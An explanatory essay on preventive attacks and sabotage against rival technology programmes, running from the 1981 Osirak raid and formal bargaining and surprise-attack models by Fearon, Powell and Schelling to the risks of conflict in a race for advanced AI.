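# Preventive Attack and Sabotage in Races for Transformative Technologies

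## What is a preventive attack on a technology programme?

In a preventive attack, a state uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a standard example. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s flew a 2,000-mile round trip to bomb Osirak, a nearly completed French-built reactor south of Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981*. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to develop nuclear weapons. According to Shafaq News's *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, Israel said it struck before the reactor started up so as to avoid radioactive contamination.

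Nobody thought Iraq was about to use a nuclear weapon. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* records that some estimates in 1981 put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away, while other intelligence reports said a year or two. Even by the shortest estimate, the weapon did not yet exist when Israel attacked. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to attack. Bombing Iraqi aircraft while crews were loading them for a raid on Tel Aviv would have been preemption.

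"Preventive" and "preemptive" describe why a state attacks, while "kinetic strike" and "sabotage" describe how. A kinetic strike is physical destruction by bombs, missiles or drones, as at Osirak. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a programme by cyber operation, tampered supplies, agents or explosives. Iraq's nuclear programme was a target of sabotage too. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, mentions covert actions against Iraqi scientists and against technology on its way to Iraq.

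### Prevention and preemption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy traces the preventive motive to a state's expectation of its own decline. Its leaders see a rival rising and fear that they will lose bargaining leverage, that the rival will keep raising its demands, and that war may come anyway on worse terms. They conclude that it is better to fight now than later. The quarrel between the two states matters less than the change in power. A promise of restraint from the rival does not remove the motive, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength (the commitment problem).

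A state preempts when it believes the other side is about to attack. It wants the first-strike advantage, which is the gain from attacking first instead of being attacked. Levy calls this a "first-mover advantage", but writers on technology races use that phrase for the lasting gain from reaching a capability first. He argues that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want a war in the short term because they expect a worse one later. Preventers may still prefer the other side to make the first move. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

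A strike is preemptive only if the attacker expects to be attacked imminently. The imminent arrival of a capability is not enough. In June 1981 Israel faced the imminent start-up of Iraq's Osirak reactor, though the date was in dispute. People often blur this distinction, sometimes because it helps their case. Braut-Hegghammer points out that advocates of the Osirak raid call it preemptive and conclude that international law permitted it. On the estimates of the time, the raid was plainly preventive, whatever its merits.

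### Limited strikes, full wars and milder measures

Israel's attack on Osirak, in Iraq, was a limited preventive strike on a single site. In a preventive war, a state tries to defeat its rival's forces or break its power as a whole. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the completed trans-Siberian railway would let Russia bring much more force to East Asia. Iraq later became the target of a preventive war as well. In 2003 American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main argument for a full invasion.

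Levy treats preventive strikes and preventive wars as two responses to the same fear. He adds that even a modest shift in power can provoke either one if it would carry the rival across a military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. An attacker that chooses a strike may still end up in a war if the target hits back, and it presumably weighs that risk beforehand.

Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as the use of open military force to counter a shift in military power. His definition leaves out covert action, arms build-ups, alliances and economic revival, though a state may adopt any of these with the same aim. Others define it more broadly. Renshon, whom Levy discusses, includes action to forestall a loss of status or prestige, and Schroeder includes action to rescue a failing international order. Levy objects that such definitions put too many things under one name and make causes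 harder to find. That seems right, but his own definition handles sabotage awkwardly, because a saboteur can wreck the same machine that a bomb can. Sabotage is better understood as a distinct method that belongs with air strikes only in that it also damages the programme.

Export controls and espionage are not attacks, because they do no damage themselves. Export controls slow a rival by denying it parts, machines or chips. Espionage lets a state learn what the rival is doing, copy its work, or find where later damage would hurt most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes a ladder of tactics against a rival's AI project, starting with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the project or quietly degrade its training process. This is followed by overt cyberattacks on chip-cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then by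 wider hostilities. An overt cyberattack is an odd case because it does damage, and so counts as an attack, but the attacker neither tries to hide it nor drops bombs.

Some writers on AI use "sabotage" more loosely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) refers to substantial actions to interfere with a rival's AI development, which might include a harsh export ban. An export ban is better treated separately because it breaks nothing, but it can still make war more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

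A state can also try to stay ahead of its rival. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine contrasts this with preventive war. A state that races still lives with the danger, and its safety depends on the rival's ambitions and appetite for risk. Attacking appeals because it might remove the danger altogether.

### What makes a technology transformative

Most new technologies give nobody a reason to attack the programmes developing them. Those that might are transformative, meaning that leaders expect them to shift power sharply, soon and lastingly. A power shift here is a change in each side's chance of winning a war, or in what each could extract by threatening one.

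All three parts of the definition appear in Levy's hypotheses about when states fight. The larger the expected shift, the more the declining state would have to concede later to avoid a war. A fast shift leaves it less time to arm, find allies or come to terms, and leaders who cannot tell how far the rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. As for permanence, Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gain in relative power to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation the critical factor behind appeasement.

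Levy also distinguishes gradual growth from "step-level" increases in strength. Armies, economies and populations grow gradually, and standard statistical measures of national power track them fairly well. A step-level increase comes from a single event, such as a technological breakthrough, a large arms sale or the completion of a railway. His examples include the Czech sale of arms to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. An unfinished weapons programme fits this pattern closely, because the rival gains little until the work is done and a great deal afterwards.

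The decision to attack depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, and they may be wrong. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. According to that paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, attack is most likely when leaders believe advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

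Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical. It argues that competition forces militaries to adapt in ways that would leave even a perfect intelligence few easy victories, so preventive conflict over AI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view. In both works the danger depends on what leaders believe, so a war over AI could begin even if the sceptics are right about the technology.

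### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance over a broad range of tasks, a definition close to the one in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use a stricter definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it has already arrived, a disagreement that must come partly from differing definitions.

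Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could quickly follow AGI if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a self-reinforcing cycle that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. Some analysts worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival could then no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, describes this as a fear of being trampled. It also cites Coates, who thinks technical conditions make such an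 advantage unlikely even for a state that is the only one with powerful AI.

Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges that this scale probably lets rivals both see and sabotage such projects, at least for now. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Osirak had no counterpart to model weights. An attacker who destroys a data centre destroys the compute in it, but a copy of the weights may be safe in another building.

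### Two hard cases

Iran bombed the Osirak reactor before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, during the Iran–Iraq war, two Iranian Phantom jets hit the reactor and did light damage. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, they were part of a larger group attacking a conventional power plant nearby. The raid raises the question of whether an attack in the middle of a war counts as preventive.

An attack made during a war can still be preventive if we define preventive attacks by their purpose. The power plant served Iraq's war effort in 1980, but the unfinished reactor contributed nothing to the fighting, so the most likely reason to hit it was what Iraq might do with it years later. Levy advises treating prevention as a motive rather than a type of war, which helps here because an attacker can have several motives at once. He cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive was sufficient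 by itself.

Wartime raids are weaker evidence of what states will risk, however. Iran was already at war with Iraq when it bombed the reactor, and the fear of starting a war is a large part of what a peacetime attacker has to overcome. Scholars classify these cases differently. Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably only three "discriminate" attacks on nuclear infrastructure and leaves out the raids of the Iran–Iraq war and the 1991 Gulf War. Yet her three include the wartime attacks of 1942–43 on the Vemork heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, which Norwegian resistance operatives carried out with Allied support to keep heavy water from the German nuclear programme. The other two are the Osirak raid and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor.

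The other hard case is a programme whose owner denies any military aim, as Iraq did. Osirak was a research reactor under international safeguards, and critics of the raid argue that the reactor's design and the monitoring kept it from being an acute danger. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable one free of safeguards, not to produce plutonium for weapons. The Independent (2021) reported on declassified American documents that strongly suggest the European builders had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The Jewish Virtual Library's statement that Iraq was "within a year" of nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with this evidence. It better fits the Iraq of 1991, when, according to Braut-Hegghammer, the country was on the threshold of a weapons capability after a far more determined effort that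 the raid had set off.

The raid still counts as preventive, because the term depends on what the attacker expects the rival to become able to do. The attacker may be mistaken about the rival's plans, its progress or both, so a state can carry out a preventive attack on a programme that would never have threatened it.

There is probably more room for such mistakes with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Companies also build leading models to sell, so a builder may truthfully deny any military aim. A rival government may still not be very reassured, because an army could later use the same model.

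### Denying a rival's lead and preserving a monopoly

A state may attack to stop a rival from getting a capability first. The Allies raided Vemork for this reason. No state had an atomic bomb in 1942, and the Allies feared that Germany would build one first. The same fear underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a relentless danger of "preemptive action", but the sabotage would be preventive, because it would come before the rival had a weapon to use.

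A state may also attack to keep a monopoly it already has. The Osirak raid also fits this description, since by most accounts Israel was already the only nuclear power in the Middle East, though it has never confirmed having nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power in the world from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not use force to keep that monopoly.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reposted under a Spanish title, applies both situations to the United States and China. It considers how either government would respond if the other seemed about to win the race to AGI, and how it would respond if it had won and then saw a challenger catching up. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but higher when a state is trying to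 preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

A state trying to stop a rival from taking the lead must act without the new capability, against an opponent who may be close to having it. A monopolist can use the capability in its attack, but may have to attack again if another challenger appears. After the Osirak attack, Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government committed Israel to stopping any hostile regime in the region from obtaining nuclear arms, and in 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor site in Syria.

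## Why would a state attack before its rival has the capability?

Fear of a stronger rival explains why a state might want to attack, but not why the two sides fail to make a deal instead. War is destructive and risky for both, so a rising state has good reason to offer concessions while it is still vulnerable, and a declining state has good reason to accept them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most theories of war explain why fighting can look attractive, but not what stops rational leaders from finding a settlement that both sides would prefer.

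### Why some deal beats war

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can fight instead of bargaining, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 on average to each player, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than a fight.

Suppose a state would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c on the state and k on its opponent, both measured as shares of the prize. Any division that gives the state a share between p − c and p + k is then better for both sides than war. The larger the losses, the wider this bargaining range.

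Fearon assumes that both sides accept that there is a true probability of victory, that they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely. The last assumption looks doubtful for a weapon, since a state either has a bomb or does not. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the argument holds without it. Two states that cannot divide something could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

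Even if some deal is always better than war, states might still fight for two reasons. Leaders may hide what they know. In 1904, for example, Japan could not convince Russia of its military strength without revealing how it planned to win. Leaders may also face a commitment problem, in which they fully understand each other but cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

Powell thinks scholars have relied too much on hidden information to explain war. Britain knew more about Hitler's aims in August 1939 than it had a year earlier, and it fought because this convinced British leaders that he wanted more than they were willing to give. Fearon, too, classifies preventive war as a commitment problem, because it can happen even when both sides agree about who is strong now and who will be strong later.

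### How a power shift breaks the deal

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, such as territory or influence. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. One state is about to lose power, so its probability of winning a war will fall from p today to r after the shift. War reduces its payoff by c per period. The state discounts future gains by a factor d, between 0 and 1, so a gain of 1 is worth d today if it comes next period and d × d if it comes the period after. A steady gain of x per period for ever is therefore worth x/(1 − d) in total.

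If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c in every period. War now is therefore worth

(p − c)/(1 − d).

Peace can pay better than that for one period only. Today the rising state is still weak, and the most it can offer is the whole prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on it is strong, and it will offer just enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is r − c. Seen from today, those later periods are worth d(r − c)/(1 − d). The best possible peace is therefore worth

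1 + d(r − c)/(1 − d).

The declining state attacks if war now is worth more than the best peace. Multiplying both values by (1 − d) turns the comparison into p − c > (1 − d) + d(r − c), and collecting terms gives

d(p − r) > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

The left side is the loss of power, slightly discounted because it starts next period. On the right, 1 − p + c is the most that the rival can add today to what the declining state would get from war. The factor (1 − d) shrinks this amount because it lasts for one period, while the loss of power is permanent. Fearon writes the condition from the rising state's side and counts the cost of war as a lump sum, but the algebra is equivalent.

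With the hypothetical values d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the threshold for attack (the right-hand side) is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Chance of winning after the shift (r) | Weighted loss of power, d(p − r) | Value of the best peace | Value of war now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 2.80 | 5.00 | Attack |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 4.60 | 5.00 | Attack |
| 0.58 | 0.018 | 5.32 | 5.00 | Accept peace |

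When r is 0.3, both sides could prefer a deal to war. Suppose the declining state keeps 0.6 of the prize in every period, before and after the shift. This is worth 6 to it, compared with 5 from war. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period, its share of 0.4 is worth 4, compared with 3 from war. But after the shift, the rising state can demand 0.8, because the declining state would then expect only 0.2 from fighting. The rising state cannot commit in advance not to make that demand, and no court or police force can hold it to such a promise.

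The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over ten periods, three percentage points at a time, each step gives a weighted loss of 0.027, which is below the threshold, and the state never attacks. The rising state can compensate it for each small loss as it occurs, but if the whole fall happens at once, one period of concessions cannot make up for it.

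Now suppose the rival's project succeeds with probability q, rather than with certainty, and that the balance of power stays the same if it fails. The expected loss of power is then q(p − r). With r = 0.3, the weighted loss is 0.27q, and attacking is better than waiting if q is above about 0.19, so a state that fears a large enough loss will attack even a project that will probably fail.

The model implies, implausibly, that the cost of war barely matters. Doubling c to 0.2 raises the threshold only from 0.05 to 0.06, because the rising state makes all the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The declining state later gets no more than it would from a war after subtracting its cost, so it has little reason to avoid that cost today.

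Powell lets the declining state make the offers instead. A patient declining state then attacks only if the shift in power is large compared with the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points, whereas a fall of about six points was enough in the example above. Under Powell's general rule, which covers both versions, bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the prize after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. The conclusion that larger shifts make attack more likely is therefore more reliable than any particular threshold, which depends heavily on which side has the stronger bargaining position.

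### What the declining state is afraid of

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an invasion. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over it because the United States relied on oil.

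The rising state does not have to be aggressive for its rival to attack. Before the First World War, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, but Fearon considers such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have given way in the Balkans to a stronger Russia, and this would have drawn Russia into asking for more, whatever it had originally intended.

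Fearon's model keeps each side's aims fixed, which if anything makes promises look more reliable than they are. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that governments change personnel and those who stay may change their minds, so even a sincere promise may not last.

The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than give in to new demands. When the time comes, it will prefer giving in to fighting a war on bad terms, and both sides know this. If it could bind itself to fight, its rival would gain nothing by growing stronger, and the declining state would not need to attack now.

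A rising state can sometimes avert a preventive attack by giving up part of what makes it stronger. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which weakened the rivals' reason to attack. This works only if the state can hand over or verifiably limit the source of its power.

### When the programme is hard to see

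In the model so far, the power shift simply happens, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. But a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, and that growth alone rarely produces them. This changes the argument considerably, because a government can consider how its rival will respond before deciding to invest.

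Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails if a rival can perfectly observe a state's decision to start a programme. The state does not start one large enough to matter, because the rival would attack. If the rival might miss the programme, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

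The rising state can have a strong incentive to try in secret. Suppose again that r is 0.3 and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. If the rising state leaves the balance of power alone, it gets 0.5 in each period, which is worth 5. An open programme brings war, which is worth 3. A secret programme that succeeds brings 0.5 now and 0.8 in every later period, which is worth 7.7. Ignoring the cost of the programme, trying in secret is worthwhile if the chance of being caught and attacked in time is below about 57 per cent.

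The other state will attack if it thinks there is more than about a 19 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme that will succeed. If it correctly puts the chance at 25 per cent, then three times out of four it will go to war over a threat that would never have arrived. Neither state is being irrational, and the attacker may even know that the threat will probably never arrive.

A visible programme is safer in this respect, but the threat of attack deters only programmes that the rival would go to war to stop. In the example, the rising state could openly pursue a project that lowered its rival's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.58, because the rival would accept that loss rather than fight. The threat also has to be believable, so the rival must be able to do real damage before the project succeeds.

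In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study technologies that could spread from one state to another. They find that if one side already has the technology, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. In the model above, a large shift means a large p − r, a likely one means a high q, and a durable one makes one period of concessions a poor substitute for lasting power. If neither side has the technology, war is more likely when the expected shift is lopsided, for example because one side is much more likely to get there. When two states have equal chances of success, neither expects to lose much on average, because each could be the one that gains.

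*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a later model in which one state works on a nuclear weapon while another watches, with imperfect intelligence about its efforts and progress. Unless the two reach a non-proliferation deal, the watching state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because many programmes stall. In the earlier example, a project with a 10 per cent chance of success gives a weighted loss of only 0.027, which is not worth a war. As the project advances, its chance of success rises and at some point becomes high enough to make war worthwhile.

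But a state that waits depends on its intelligence. It may miss the rival's progress and fail to attack before the rival has the weapon, or overestimate that progress and start a war by mistake. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that once the rival has the weapon, the other state concedes more and no war follows, so a state that waits too long cannot correct the mistake later. Israel attacked Osirak shortly before it expected the reactor to start, which is consistent with waiting until late, though the risk of contamination may also explain the timing.

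Uncertainty can also make an attack less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a rival who doubts that a dangerous capability is possible, or that its owner would misuse it, needs less reassurance. In the model, a promise can prevent an attack even if the rival does not fully believe it, as long as the promise lowers the perceived danger below the level at which attacking is worthwhile.

### Objections to the model

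The model assumes that leaders know p and r, but leaders often misjudge trends in power. The calculation works just as well with mistaken estimates, because leaders who wrongly expect a large, sudden decline will attack for the same reason as leaders who are right to expect one. So the model may predict what leaders do without showing that they were wise to do it.

However, if beliefs are what count, as this defence holds, a historian can explain almost any war afterwards by choosing suitable values for p and r. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the related criticism that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. That seems a fair warning about single cases. The model is more useful for comparing situations, since it implies that fast, large and lasting shifts are more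 dangerous than slow, small or temporary ones.

Another objection is that delaying the rival may be better than fighting it. The declining state in the model can only attack or accept what it is offered, whereas a real government can also build up its forces, look for allies or slow its rival by denying it parts. Any of these might keep r from falling so far, and even a slightly higher r could be enough to make peace the better choice.

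Powell's partial reply is that holding off a rival costs money every year. If two patient states together spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms, and a war would destroy only 10 per cent, then at least one of them would do better to fight and, if it wins, stop paying. President Eisenhower considered this reasoning in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterrence continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Leaders do make this calculation, but it does not always favour war, and in this case the United States kept paying for deterrence.

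A strike may also only delay the shift. This is probably the most serious problem in applying the model to a raid on a reactor or a laboratory, because in the model the winner of a war takes the prize for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is destroyed. A bombed programme can start again, and the rising state is no better able to make binding promises than before.

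Delay is worth much less than a permanent solution. With r = 0.3, each period of delay saves the declining state 0.3. Preventing the shift permanently is worth 2.7 today, while delaying it for three periods is worth about 0.73, or 27 per cent as much, before subtracting the cost of the attack. A raid that only delays the rival may also make it try harder, as Iraq did after Osirak. But a limited raid can cost far less than a full war, and delay may be enough if the rival's government is likely to change, or if the attacker can use the time to build a defence or negotiate a better settlement.

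Finally, the preventive motive may not be enough to cause a war by itself. Fearon cites Levy, who argues that it rarely is, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both can be right if the motive is common but usually combines with other causes.

Powell suggests that one such cause may be domestic politics. If winning a war would help a ruling faction stay in power, that faction may refuse a settlement that would be better for the country as a whole. Fearon thinks hidden information probably also acts together with the preventive motive, and he accepts that this motive did not cause the First World War on its own. At the start of the July 1914 crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to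 risk a refusal.

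## How does an arms race make an attack more or less tempting?

In Fearon's model of preventive war, only one state grows stronger, while in an arms race both states build in response to each other. Building can weaken a state's motive to attack, because a state that keeps pace does not expect to lose much power. But rivals rarely stay level, and a state that is briefly ahead and expects to be overtaken can have a stronger motive to attack, because it may never have a better chance.

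Nazi Germany was in this position in 1939. It had rearmed early, but its rivals had more resources and sped up their own rearmament after the Munich agreement of September 1938. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler accepted in 1939 that the race had turned against him and that time was therefore on his rivals' side. He wanted conquest regardless of the race, so it probably explains the timing of his attack better than his motive.

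A race also leaves less time for alternatives to an attack, such as diplomacy and alliances. How much this matters depends on how bad leaders think losing the race would be. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

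### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but states have few measures that harmless. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough to do that could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade.

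Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, thought Germany's navy threatened Britain but Britain's navy did not threaten Germany. He told King Edward VII that if the German navy became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British navy could also seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

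Two states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into a race, because each may take the other's new weapons as evidence of hostile plans. But a state cannot safely assume that its rival is merely frightened. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s were so wary of mistaking fear for hostility that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

The dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without threatening anyone. It is also milder when defending is easier than attacking. Fortifications can meet both conditions, but a state can use long-range missiles to start an attack as well as to deter one.

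### Stable races and stable crises

An arms race is stable when neither side gains by building more. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Jervis links the stability of a race to how much a side must build to offset its rival's new forces. If one side can offset 100 attacking guns with 50 in prepared positions, and its rival can offset those 50 with 25 more, each response is smaller than the last and the race dies down. If a side needs 120 guns to offset every 100, the race speeds up.

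Crisis stability depends on whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait. An arms race can be unstable while crises are stable, as when two states keep spending heavily on fortresses that neither could storm. Two states could also stop building altogether and still have unstable crises, because their bombers sit on open airfields where whoever attacked first could destroy them.

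Fearon has also studied arming and finds that states either fight at the outset or build up to a level at which a sudden further build-up would not be worthwhile. Large, expensive forces may therefore keep the peace between two rivals, and the time before those forces exist may be more dangerous.

Crisis stability does not prevent every war. In September 1939 there was little pressure to strike first on the western front, where the armies took up defensive positions because almost everyone except Hitler expected attackers to suffer enormous losses. But Hitler wanted to change Europe's borders and had already invaded Poland.

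### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two states that both prefer peace may still attack because each fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could build on each other even between rational opponents. The version in his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

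Suppose two states must each either strike or wait. If both wait, each gets 10. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker gets 6 and the other gets −20. If both strike, each gets −10. Neither state wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace.

Let p be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p. Waiting is better if 10 − 30p > 6 − 16p, or p < 4/14 (about 0.29). A state that prefers peace should therefore attack if it thinks its rival has a one-in-three chance of attacking.

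Schelling's general rule compares the losses from two mistakes. A state that strikes a rival that would have waited gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. If it waits and the rival strikes, it gets −20 instead of −10, a loss of 10. A state should therefore wait as long as the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), are below 4/10, which means p must be below about 0.29. If waiting while the rival strikes gave −50 instead of −20, the second loss would be 40, the odds would have to be below 4/40, and the limit on p would fall to about 0.09.

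| Situation | Both wait | Strike while rival waits | Wait while rival strikes | Both strike | Waiting is best if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 6 | −20 | −10 | 0.29 |
| A surprise attack does more damage | 10 | 6 | −50 | −10 | 0.09 |
| The state expects to fall behind | 7 | 6 | −20 | −10 | 0.09 |
| Both sides can retaliate after any attack | 10 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 1 |

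The third row connects this game to preventive attack. A state that expects to fall behind gets less from peace, because it will have to make concessions later. If peace is worth 7 to it instead of 10, it loses only 1 by striking a rival that would have waited, so a much smaller fear of attack is enough to make it strike. If peace is worth less than 6, it attacks even when it is sure its rival would have waited, and the attack is purely preventive. If peace is worth between 6 and 10, it has both preventive and preemptive motives to attack.

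Schelling found that fear does not spiral between calculating opponents, even though each side fears the other's fear. Suppose both sides know that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through madness or accident. This is below the threshold of 29 per cent, so both choose to wait, each knows that the other will wait, and the risk does not grow. If one side's chance rises to 30 per cent, the other will strike to protect itself. The first side can predict this, so it strikes as well, and war becomes certain.

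Each side's fear does increase the other's if both respond to fear by becoming more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will set the system to react to weaker signals. This causes more false alarms, which give its rival reason to do the same. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 per cent plus half the chance it attributes to the other. Both chances settle at 10 per cent. If each side instead adds 85 per cent of the other's chance, both settle at 33 per cent, which is above the limit in the starting example, so both sides would strike.

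### Why second-strike forces matter

In the last row of the table, both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Striking first no longer saves a state from destruction, so it should wait if there is any chance that no attack is coming. Even if an attack is certain, it gains nothing by striking first.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used a similar calculation to judge American weapons. He defined the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack above which the Soviets would prefer to strike first, and argued that the United States should try to raise this threshold. Missile submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles would do this, because a surprise attack could not destroy them all.

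Ellsberg's example of a bad choice was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation, though their added striking power might seem to strengthen deterrence. The missiles would be most useful in an American first strike, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to fear one and to attack before it came. On this reasoning, a weapon that its owner must use early or lose can make both sides less safe.

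A state can therefore benefit from making its rival less vulnerable to surprise attack. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. He also notes that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for fewer missiles. Suppose that a state needs 10 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that a rival with an equally large force can destroy 80 per cent of its missiles. If each side has 100, then 20 survive. If a treaty limits each side to 40, only 8 survive, which is too few to retaliate, and a first strike may look worthwhile.

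Jervis concludes that second-strike forces also make racing less necessary. A state can offset a rival's expensive attempt to gain a first-strike advantage by spending much less on protecting its own forces. Both sides can be secure at once, and neither has to respond quickly when the other builds more. They may still fight over allies or distant interests, and each must convince the other that it would retaliate.

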